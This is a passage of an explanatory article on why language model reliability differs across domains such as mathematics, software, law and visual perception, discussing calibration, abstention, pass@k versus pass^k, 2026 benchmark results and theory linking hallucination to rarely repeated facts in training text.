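# Why language model reliability differs so much from one domain to another

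## What reliability means and where a model's abilities come from

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes text in response to requests. People use the same model to prove theorems, write software, read charts and find the statute that governs a dispute. It does some of these jobs far more reliably than others, and how reliably it does a job often has little to do with how hard people find it.

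Two results from November 2026 show the contrast. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model, according to a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The same month, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reported how 33 models did on 500 questions from cases that Thai courts had already decided. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1 with a tool for searching the law in force, scored 7.78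 out of 10 on the Thai Bar Council's rubric.

Models from one family helped resolve a 167-year-old conjecture but lost more than a fifth of the marks on settled legal cases. Why does reliability differ so much between domains, meaning fields of use such as mathematics, software, law or medicine?

The two results are not fully comparable. The proof took months of expert-guided work with Claude, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge needed only one success, and Lean could expose false steps along the way. The legal test marked whatever answer the model gave. People comparing domains often overlook the difference between being right at least once and being right every time.

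The usual name for this unevenness, "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023). In that study, researchers gave GPT-4 to some of 758 management consultants but not to the rest. The model helped consultants work faster and better on 18 tasks. On another task, which the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, about 84% of consultants without it got the right answer, compared with 60 to 71% of those with it.

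### Accuracy, reliability, calibration and abstention

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, usually on one try each. Reliability is how consistently it gives correct output across repeated tries and closely related questions. Suppose two models have 90% accuracy. One misses the same tenth of the questions every time, and the other misses any given question one time in ten. Users of the first model can learn which questions not to give it, but users of the second have to check every answer.

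Researchers define reliability differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted measures that don't depend on accuracy. Their score for consistency of outcome on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 0 if the model succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds, but also 1 if it always fails. This score is sensible for an engineer who wants predictable behaviour. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead defines reliability as reproducible success, which is closer to what a patient or a client cares about.

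A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence, taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging those differences, with more weight on bins that contain more answers. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check. That also requires discrimination, which means that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

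These qualities don't improve together. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two tests for agents (models that carry out tasks using tools), running each model five times on every task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, but outcome consistency stayed low. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service but not on GAIA, a test of web browsing and multi-step research.

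Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to the other 30, while the second gives five wrong answers and abstains from (declines to answer) the other 25. Both have an accuracy of 70%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, so it is 100% for the first model and 17% for the second.

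Law has the best-known failures of this kind. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) recounts that since late 2022 courts have sanctioned lawyers and people representing themselves for filings that cite authorities which don't exist or don't support the point. It also reports earlier evaluations in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries, and general-purpose models on at least 58%. Those figures mostly describe older models, and they count errors as a share of all queries, not of the questions missed. On Thai statutes, the strongest models now do much better. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1, answering from memory, cited 6,157 sections of law and invented none of them, while the much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of the sections it cited. Fable 5.1 still scored only 7.40 out of 10 in that setting, for reasons other than invented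 statutes.

### Once in k tries, or every time

Three measures make the difference between occasional and dependable success exact. Pass@1 is the chance that a single try is correct, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is correct, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k are. If a model has the same chance p of success on every try at a task, and the tries are independent, then

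pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If p is 97% and k is four, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.03⁴, or 99.9999%, while the chance of four successes in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The chance of twenty successes in a row is 54%. A business that needs the same job done correctly twenty times in a row would therefore see at least one failure almost half the time, even with an error rate that looks negligible on a benchmark.

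Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where unit tests can pick the working program out of a hundred failures, so the user can get the correct answer that pass@k counts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, because an airline passenger gets one conversation and has no test suite. The same problem arises in any domain where no program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A high pass@k there means only that a correct answer is somewhere among the attempts.

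The formulas above assume that p is the same for every task, which is never true in real tests. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single try and about 25% on all of eight tries. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The tasks must therefore have varied a lot in difficulty, and the model must have solved a fair number of them nearly every time. As a rough guide, errors fall almost at random across the tasks if pass^k is close to pass@1 raised to the power k, while the model keeps failing the same tasks if pass^k is close to pass@1 itself.

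In practice researchers run each task n times, count c successes, and ask how often k runs drawn from those n would all be correct:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over tasks. With five successes in six runs, only five of the fifteen possible sets of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is one third, while pass@4 is 1. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, extend the same arithmetic from repeated tries to closely related versions of a question.

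A small difference between pass@k and pass^k can mean that a model fails consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, reports results for GLM-5.3-Flash with three attempts per task. On one group of 48 tasks, the model succeeded at least once on 54% and every time on 31%. On another group of 18 tasks, both figures were zero. More attempts would help on the first group if the user can recognize a successful one, but on the second group three attempts were no better than one.

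### Where the abilities come from

A model acquires its abilities through several kinds of training, and tools extend them afterwards.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. Software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next becomes a little more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument this way because they all help to predict text, but the training objective does not distinguish true sentences from false ones.

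After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not dependably answer questions, so developers improve its answers through post-training. They usually start by training it on examples of good answers, then ask people to pick the better of two answers. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as people would, and adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. This method works in any domain where people have opinions about answers. However, it rewards what raters approve of, and a rater who has no time to look up a citation may well approve of a wrong one that is stated confidently.

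Other post-training replaces the human rater with a program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker such as a test suite or a proof checker accepts some attempts, and training makes whatever led to the accepted ones more likely. Developers can do this at great scale without a human reading anything, as long as a checker exists.

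A model's parameters no longer change once it is in use, but it can use tools to search a database, or to run code it has just written and read the error message.

It is hard to tell from outside how much each stage of training contributes to the unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest as possibilities to investigate that different pretraining data might make a model's abilities more even and that RLVR might make them less even by pushing towards specific goals. Mineault (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, proposes that the data is responsible, because some abilities, such as keeping track of one's own uncertainty, are hard to infer from behaviour and so are learned poorly from a record of it. The Thai legal test gives firmer evidence that later training, though it can greatly improve how a model answers,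 does not always supply missing knowledge. The test included nine models that developers had trained further on Thai or legal text, and without a search tool they recalled little more law than the models used for comparison.

Five explanations for the gaps between domains attach to different points in this sequence:

- Redundancy, meaning how many times and in how many wordings a fact appears in the training text, acts in pretraining, where repetition fixes the fact in the parameters.
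- The cleanliness of the text acts in pretraining as well, since errors and contradictions pull the model's predictions in several directions.
- Training on answers that a program can check acts in post-training, and it favours mathematics and software because checkers are plentiful there.
- Executable feedback, such as an error message or a failed test, acts at the time of use, when the model can still repair its work.
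- Evaluation artifacts, which are differences in scores produced by the test and not by the model, arise after all of this, when somebody measures the result.

### Domains and task types

Each domain contains several kinds of task. A lawyer recalls a statute, reasons about how it applies to the facts, files a document before the deadline and judges whether the client should settle. Mathematicians also recall and judge, but mathematics tests mostly test reasoning. A model's reliability may therefore differ between two domains because it differs between kinds of task.

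Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of reasoning questions and 60% of recall questions in every domain. It would score 91.5% on a mathematics test that is 90% reasoning and 10% recall, but 70.5% on a law test that is 30% reasoning and 70% recall. The 21-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions, since the model is equally good at each type in both domains. Morris and colleagues make a similar distinction between cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and practical skills, such as coding, and they note that a model's profile may change once it has tools.

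Akarajaradwong and colleagues took law apart in roughly this way. They tested each model from memory, then with a search tool, then with the court's own statute sections in front of it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best model with openly released weights, scored about 3.8 from memory, 6.39 with search and 6.38 with the sections supplied. Recall was costing it about 2.6 points, and search recovered all of them. By comparison, the average score of the 33 models varied by only 0.75 points across 17 fields of Thai law. For the five strongest models recall is no longer the main trouble. Even with the right sections in hand they scored between 7.58 and 8.04, and what they still lacked was mostly the reasoning from the statute to the case. (The graders were themselves language models, calibrated against human bar examiners, so some of the missing marks may belong to the grading.)

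Task type doesn't account for everything, though. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) compares three non-frontier models on two data protection laws. When asked which article contains a given rule, the models were right 94 to 100% of the time on the European Union's GDPR, but only 6.5 to 40% of the time on the Saudi equivalent. On 60 to 77% of the Saudi questions, they cited a wrong, repealed or nonexistent article. The two tests share a domain and a task, which is pure recall, and differ only in the law.

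## How large the gaps are in 2026

Comparisons between whole domains are rarely as clean as the one between European and Saudi data protection law. Tests of law, code and vision differ in difficulty, strictness of marking and choice of questions, so a difference between two published scores may have little to do with the domains.

### Recall of obscure facts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to test factual recall in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The questions cover 42 topics, and each has one short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place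 or the error JavaScript gives when a program tries to delete a particular kind of property.

Models answer from memory, without tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a). From these counts come the test's own index and the hallucination rate defined earlier:

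index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) and hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or answers nothing. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so the other 33 did no better than if they had answered nothing. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then the index equals 100 × (A − H(1 − A)). Each of the three numbers can be calculated from the other two, which is how the values marked "about" below were obtained.

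| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | about 73% | 43 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, but scored lower on the index because it guessed so often.

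The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, where GPT-6 Astra was narrowly first with 44. Scores had risen by about 40 points in ten months, mostly because models knew more. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, correct answers rose from 36% to 67% of all questions, while wrong answers fell only from about 31% to about 24%. Fable 5.1 missed far fewer questions, but it answered most of those wrongly instead of abstaining. Had it kept the older model's hallucination rate, its index would have been about 51. Its judgement didn't necessarily get worse, since the questions it still missed may have been unusually tempting to answer, but better judgement is unlikely to explain the gain.

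A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. The lowest rate on the same leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

In October the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The new version drops questions that had become too easy or were public, and corrects ambiguous ones. Models score two points lower on average, so the old and new results are roughly comparable. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its wider Intelligence Index v5. The newest models still guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both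 released in November.

AA-Omniscience's published results don't show which domain is hardest. They rank models against each other within each domain. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The published chart also rescales the scores separately for each domain, so that the best model there is green and the worst is red. If, for example, scores ran from −60 to 10 in law and from −20 to 40 in software, both columns would run from red to green, and nobody could tell from the chart that software was easier.

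Unscaled scores would help only somewhat, because Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. If this filtering removed most of the easy questions in a domain, the domain's average score partly reflects the filtering. The rankings are still useful to someone choosing a model for one field. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

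HLE-Diamond gives a cleaner comparison of recall with reasoning because it uses the same grader and answer format for both. It is a refined set of 1,000 very hard questions from an earlier test called Humanity's Last Exam. Half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but only 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half, leaving gaps of 20 and 28 points.

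### Easy questions, asked more than once

Some of the most surprising failures are on questions that need no expertise. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 such prompts in 136 families of four. They cover 20 basic abilities, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions. One prompt shows some coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

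Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and for every family they succeeded at least once in four tries. The strict measure, family pass^4, requires a model to get all four variants in a family right across repeated attempts. The same five models scored between 80.5 and 92.4% on this measure. Their average was 85.8%, which means that on average they failed at least once in about one family out of seven. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

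The formula p^k predicts part of the drop from 97% to 86%, since a single attempt at each of the four prompts already gives 0.97⁴, or 89%. All twelve models that Kelly and colleagues compared more closely solved at least 98.5% of families at least once, yet the weakest got only 18.6% right every time. A test that counted any success in four tries would show almost no difference between these models.

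Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging position, direction or path makes up 31% of all errors, and miscounting objects another 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Images appear in 316 of the prompts, or 58%, so image prompts would produce most of the errors even if models handled images as well as text. But visual perception errors can only occur on prompts with images, so an image prompt led to at least 1.9 times as many wrong answers as a text prompt, on average. Longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

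The researchers deliberately looked for easy questions that models get wrong, so the best models' error rate of 2 to 4% on this test shouldn't be taken as their error rate on all easy questions. To enter the test, a seed prompt had to be simple to explain, easy for people and absurd for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to have failed it at least once in four tries in May or June 2026.

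Physics shows that what is hard for people can be very different from what is hard for models. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and when it launched, seven frontier models solved 30 of them on all five attempts. These models could run code, unlike the ones counting mugs, but their consistency is still remarkable for systems that lose track of objects in a picture.

### Scores in mathematics, science, code, law and medicine

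Competition mathematics has become too easy to separate the best models. According to figures that Morris and colleagues collected, Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, averaged 14.25 out of 15 on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Artificial Analysis now lists that exam among its legacy tests. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has also become too easy, so Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index in September. Mathematicians now learn more from whether a model can help prove something new, such as the Riemann hypothesis, but that doesn't produce a percentage to compare with a law score.

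The table lists the top scores on harder tests. The legal score comes from the November study of Thai court cases, and the others come from the October index.

| Task | Test | Leading score | How it is graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research physics | CritPt v2, 40 hardest questions | 72%, GPT-6 Astra | Official grading server |
| Scientific computing work | Terminal-Bench-Science | 63%, GPT-6 Astra | Test suite; every test must pass |
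| Work in a computer terminal | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67%, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Test suite |
| Changes to real software projects | FrontierCode 2.0 | 46%, Claude Opus 5.5 | Tests and a language model with a rubric; one serious failure scores zero |
| Questions about long documents | GDP.pdf | 33%, Muse Wonder Full | Language model with a rubric; every criterion must be met |
| Thai court cases | NitiBench+ | 7.78 out of 10, Claude Fable 5.1 with search | Language models calibrated against bar examiners |

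November's models have already changed the top rankings. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Terminal-Bench-Science and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the physics test.

Models score much higher on the Thai law test than on FrontierCode, but this doesn't show that they are far better at Thai law than at software, because the two tests are graded differently. FrontierCode measures whether the maintainer of a real project would accept the change, and one serious fault cancels everything else the model did well. The Thai test gives partial credit. If a rubric has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, its work would average 95% with partial credit but would pass only 36% of the time if it had to meet all 20.

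Grading in law and medicine also depends much more on judgement. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, has 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. A model reads the case documents and drafts a document such as a memo or deposition summary, and according to Artificial Analysis, a single language model marks the draft criterion by criterion. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) similarly uses a language model to mark replies to 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% when the test came out in May 2025, but that result is too old to indicate much about current models. In both fields, a score depends on what the rubric's writers included and how well the grading model applied it. A test suite can also be badly written, but it marks the same answer the same way each time, which a grading model may not.

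Benchmarks that span several domains avoid some of these problems. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including law, biology, finance and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering. So even one of the strongest models isn't necessarily better at code than at other work. A high rank also doesn't mean that a model's work is good enough to use. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

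### Two attempts at a common scale

Percentage scores on different tests don't share a unit, so some researchers have tried to measure performance in a common one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied this measure to existing benchmarks. In July 2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen.

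Those lengths are badly out of date. At the time, horizons in software and reasoning were doubling every two to six months, and those in computer use were growing about as fast. A 40-fold to 100-fold gap is five to seven doublings, which at four months each puts computer use around two years behind software. The ratios are rough because METR had to estimate human times for some of the benchmarks. A horizon at 50% success also measures what a model can sometimes do, so users can't infer from it how long a task can be before the model stops being dependable.

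Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, suggest using the spread of human ability as the unit instead. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the average human score μ, and divide by the standard deviation of human scores σ, which measures how much people differ:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group. They cap z at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores across N tasks:

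J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ).

A J of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people at everything, so a model that is equally bad at everything also gets 0.

In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the AIME, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, for a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8, for a z-score of −1.02. These z-scores give a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 on the AIME and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1. Its J was lower, at 0.91, because the model had improved more on the puzzles than on mathematics.

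Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to illustrate the method, and the example also shows a weakness in it. They treat the strong young mathematicians who sit the AIME as an expert baseline, but have no such expert group for the visual puzzles. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults, both models would almost certainly reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and J would be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would still look smoother, but both would look much more uneven than they do with the expert baseline.

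A falling J isn't always an improvement either, since J could fall because a model got worse at mathematics. Because the example starts from average scores, it also doesn't show whether a model always fails the same puzzles or fails at random.

### Which comparisons are like for like

A fair comparison between domains would use the same model, tools, scoring rule and method of choosing questions in each. No published comparison does all of this, but some come much closer than others.

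| Comparison | Like for like? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge questions in HLE-Diamond | Mostly | Same models, grader and format, though nobody has shown the two halves to be equally hard |
| One try and repeated success in Humanity's First Exam | Yes | Same model and same prompts; only the counting rule changes |
| Image and text prompts in Humanity's First Exam | Mostly | Same models and scoring, but the makers chose prompts that had caused failures |
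| Two models in one AA-Omniscience domain | Yes | Same questions and grader |
| Two domains in the AA-Omniscience chart | No | Each domain has its own colour scale |
| Time horizons in software and computer use | Partly | Same unit, but some human times are estimates and the tools differ |
| Leading scores on FrontierCode, CritPt and NitiBench+ | No | Different models, tools and rules for partial credit |

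## How often a fact appears in the training text

HLE-Diamond showed that recall is a weak point even for the best models. Recall can also vary greatly within one kind of task, as it did between the GDPR and the Saudi data protection law. People have presumably written far more about the GDPR, so its contents appeared more often in the training text.

Repetition helps because a single appearance in pretraining makes a sentence only slightly more probable, and later text on other subjects can partly undo the increase. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while the birthday of someone with a single obituary appears once.

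How often a fact appears in the training text matters much more for some facts than for others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the year the novel *The Shining* came out with the statement that 2.345754 is less than 8.754. A model can't work out from other facts that the novel appeared in 1977, so the date has to be in its training text. A model that has learned how decimals work can compare the two numbers even if neither appeared in its training text. Researchers call facts like the date arbitrary and facts like the comparison systematic.

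### Why errors arise even from error-free text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that predicts text well must make some errors, even if its training text contains no false statements. The paper shows this by turning the model into a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting training documents word for word, but it would not predict new text well.

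Plausible strings of text are divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and the classifier has to tell them apart. Half of its test strings come from the training text and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can be used as the classifier because it assigns a probability to every string. The classifier accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise.

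This classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each one reveals errors that the model would generate.

- Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of all the errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it must generate errors at least 10% of the time.
- Suppose the classifier also rejects valid strings that make up 10% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, it puts the same total probability on the accepted strings as the training text does, which is 90%. The other 10% must then lie on rejected strings. A rejected valid string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and valid strings are far fewer than errors, so nearly all of that 10% goes to errors.

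The classifier misjudges 10% of its test in this example, but the model generates errors about 20% of the time. In general,

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the model's error rate, err_IIV is the classifier's error rate ("IIV" stands for "is it valid?"), and δ is the difference between the total probability that the model puts on accepted strings and the share of the training text that they make up. Generating valid text is in this sense at least as hard as recognizing it.

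The argument is strong only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this after pretraining. If a model put too little total probability on the accepted strings, scaling up their probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. A small δ is a weaker condition than calibration in the earlier sense because it concerns only one threshold. The condition can still fail after post-training. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

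### The singleton bound

If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, no classifier can distinguish the correct date from incorrect ones. A model's error rate on arbitrary facts like birthdays therefore depends on how often the answer was missing from its training text.

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. When many species have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet.

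A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training text. If the text contains N statements of facts of some kind, and S of them are singletons, then the singleton rate is sr = S/N. For arbitrary facts, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. It is 364 for birthdays.

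If the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. If users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, about one question in five will concern someone whose birthday is not in the text. A calibrated model answers these questions anyway, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it will be wrong on roughly 20% of all birthday questions. Any mistakes about birthdays that are in the text add to this error rate.

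These numbers only illustrate the idea, because the third term exceeds 1 when N = 1,000 and the theorem then guarantees nothing. With the same singleton rate, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 15% of the time for ten million statements and at least 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to the theorem's lower bound for facts of this kind.

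In the bound, N is the number of statements, not the number of people. If a text mentions 200 people's birthdays once each and 800 people's birthdays ten times each, a fifth of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 200/8,200, or only 2.4%. A model could also memorize every singleton and still face the same share of questions about people who don't appear in the text, so the singletons aren't necessarily the facts it gets wrong.

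The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, that knowing one answer doesn't help with another, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training text is free of errors. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates if the text has errors or facts can be stated in several ways.

The bound doesn't cover systematic facts, since a model can get those right by learning the rule. It also doesn't restrict a model that abstains. A database of known answers with a calculator attached never makes an error if it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the system gives that reply far more often than it appears in the text the system learned from, which makes δ large. Developers could in principle train language models to do the same, though Kalai and colleagues argue that tests which reward guessing discourage it.

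An earlier version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions or abstentions. It assumed that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true, which *Innovation* (2026) calls the "Regular Facts" assumption. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for science or mathematics, where some untested conjectures are much more plausible than others.

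Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by varying the singleton rate. They trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have reached nearly 100%, but these models became less calibrated as singletons became more common, so their lower error rate is consistent with the bound. T5 and GPT-2, two older language models, also made more errors when fine-tuned on invented biographies with more singletons.

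The researchers then kept the singleton rate fixed and repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of T5-Small's training. The model's false statements fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. The repetition apparently led it to write more about the facts it had learned best, without teaching it many more. So a model that makes few errors when the topic is left open may still fail when a user asks a specific question. The evidence comes from small models and artificial text, and two of the people who developed the theory reviewed the paper.

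### Counting the documents behind an answer

The bound concerns facts that never appeared in the training text. Whether a model can recall a fact that appeared once, or ten times, has to be measured. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to measure this by examining the text that models were trained on.

Researchers used software to find the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each quiz question, they then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 such documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

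BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models at the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten training documents were relevant to the question, and above 55% when about 10,000 were. The smaller BLOOM and GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern with lower accuracy.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the text. The second model was much less accurate on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did about equally badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that relevant documents cause the higher accuracy, although the second model also had less training overall.

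Unlike the models, people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But they could see a background text while answering, so this shows only that the questions aren't hard for someone who has the answer in front of them, not that people would remember rare facts better than BLOOM did. When GPT-Neo models also got the right paragraph, their accuracy no longer dropped on rare facts, which is why a search tool can make up for weak recall.

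More text from the web may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five datasets that different groups had collected in different ways, and found that questions with many relevant documents in one dataset nearly always had many in the others (rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97). If this is still true of today's training text, models from different companies will tend to be unreliable on the same facts.

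BLOOM is now very old, but later work supports the basic finding. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both halves of each fact. On a multiple-choice test, the models were right 26 to 33% of the time about facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79 to 89% of the time about more common ones. Models with around 400 million parameters beat those with around 200 million on the rarer facts, but not consistently on the common ones.

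### Ten times the literature or ten times the parameters

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combines frequency and model size in one formula, whereas earlier research had mostly treated them separately. For example, Sun and colleagues' Head-to-Tail benchmark showed that accuracy declined from popular to obscure facts across a range of models.

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas, which produced 8,913 references. An automated service looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. Multiplying the two scores gives the reference's quality, from 0 to 1. In a check against human reviewers, the service never accepted an invented reference,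 though it missed some real ones. One of the researchers co-founded the company that runs the service.

They fitted the formula to 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

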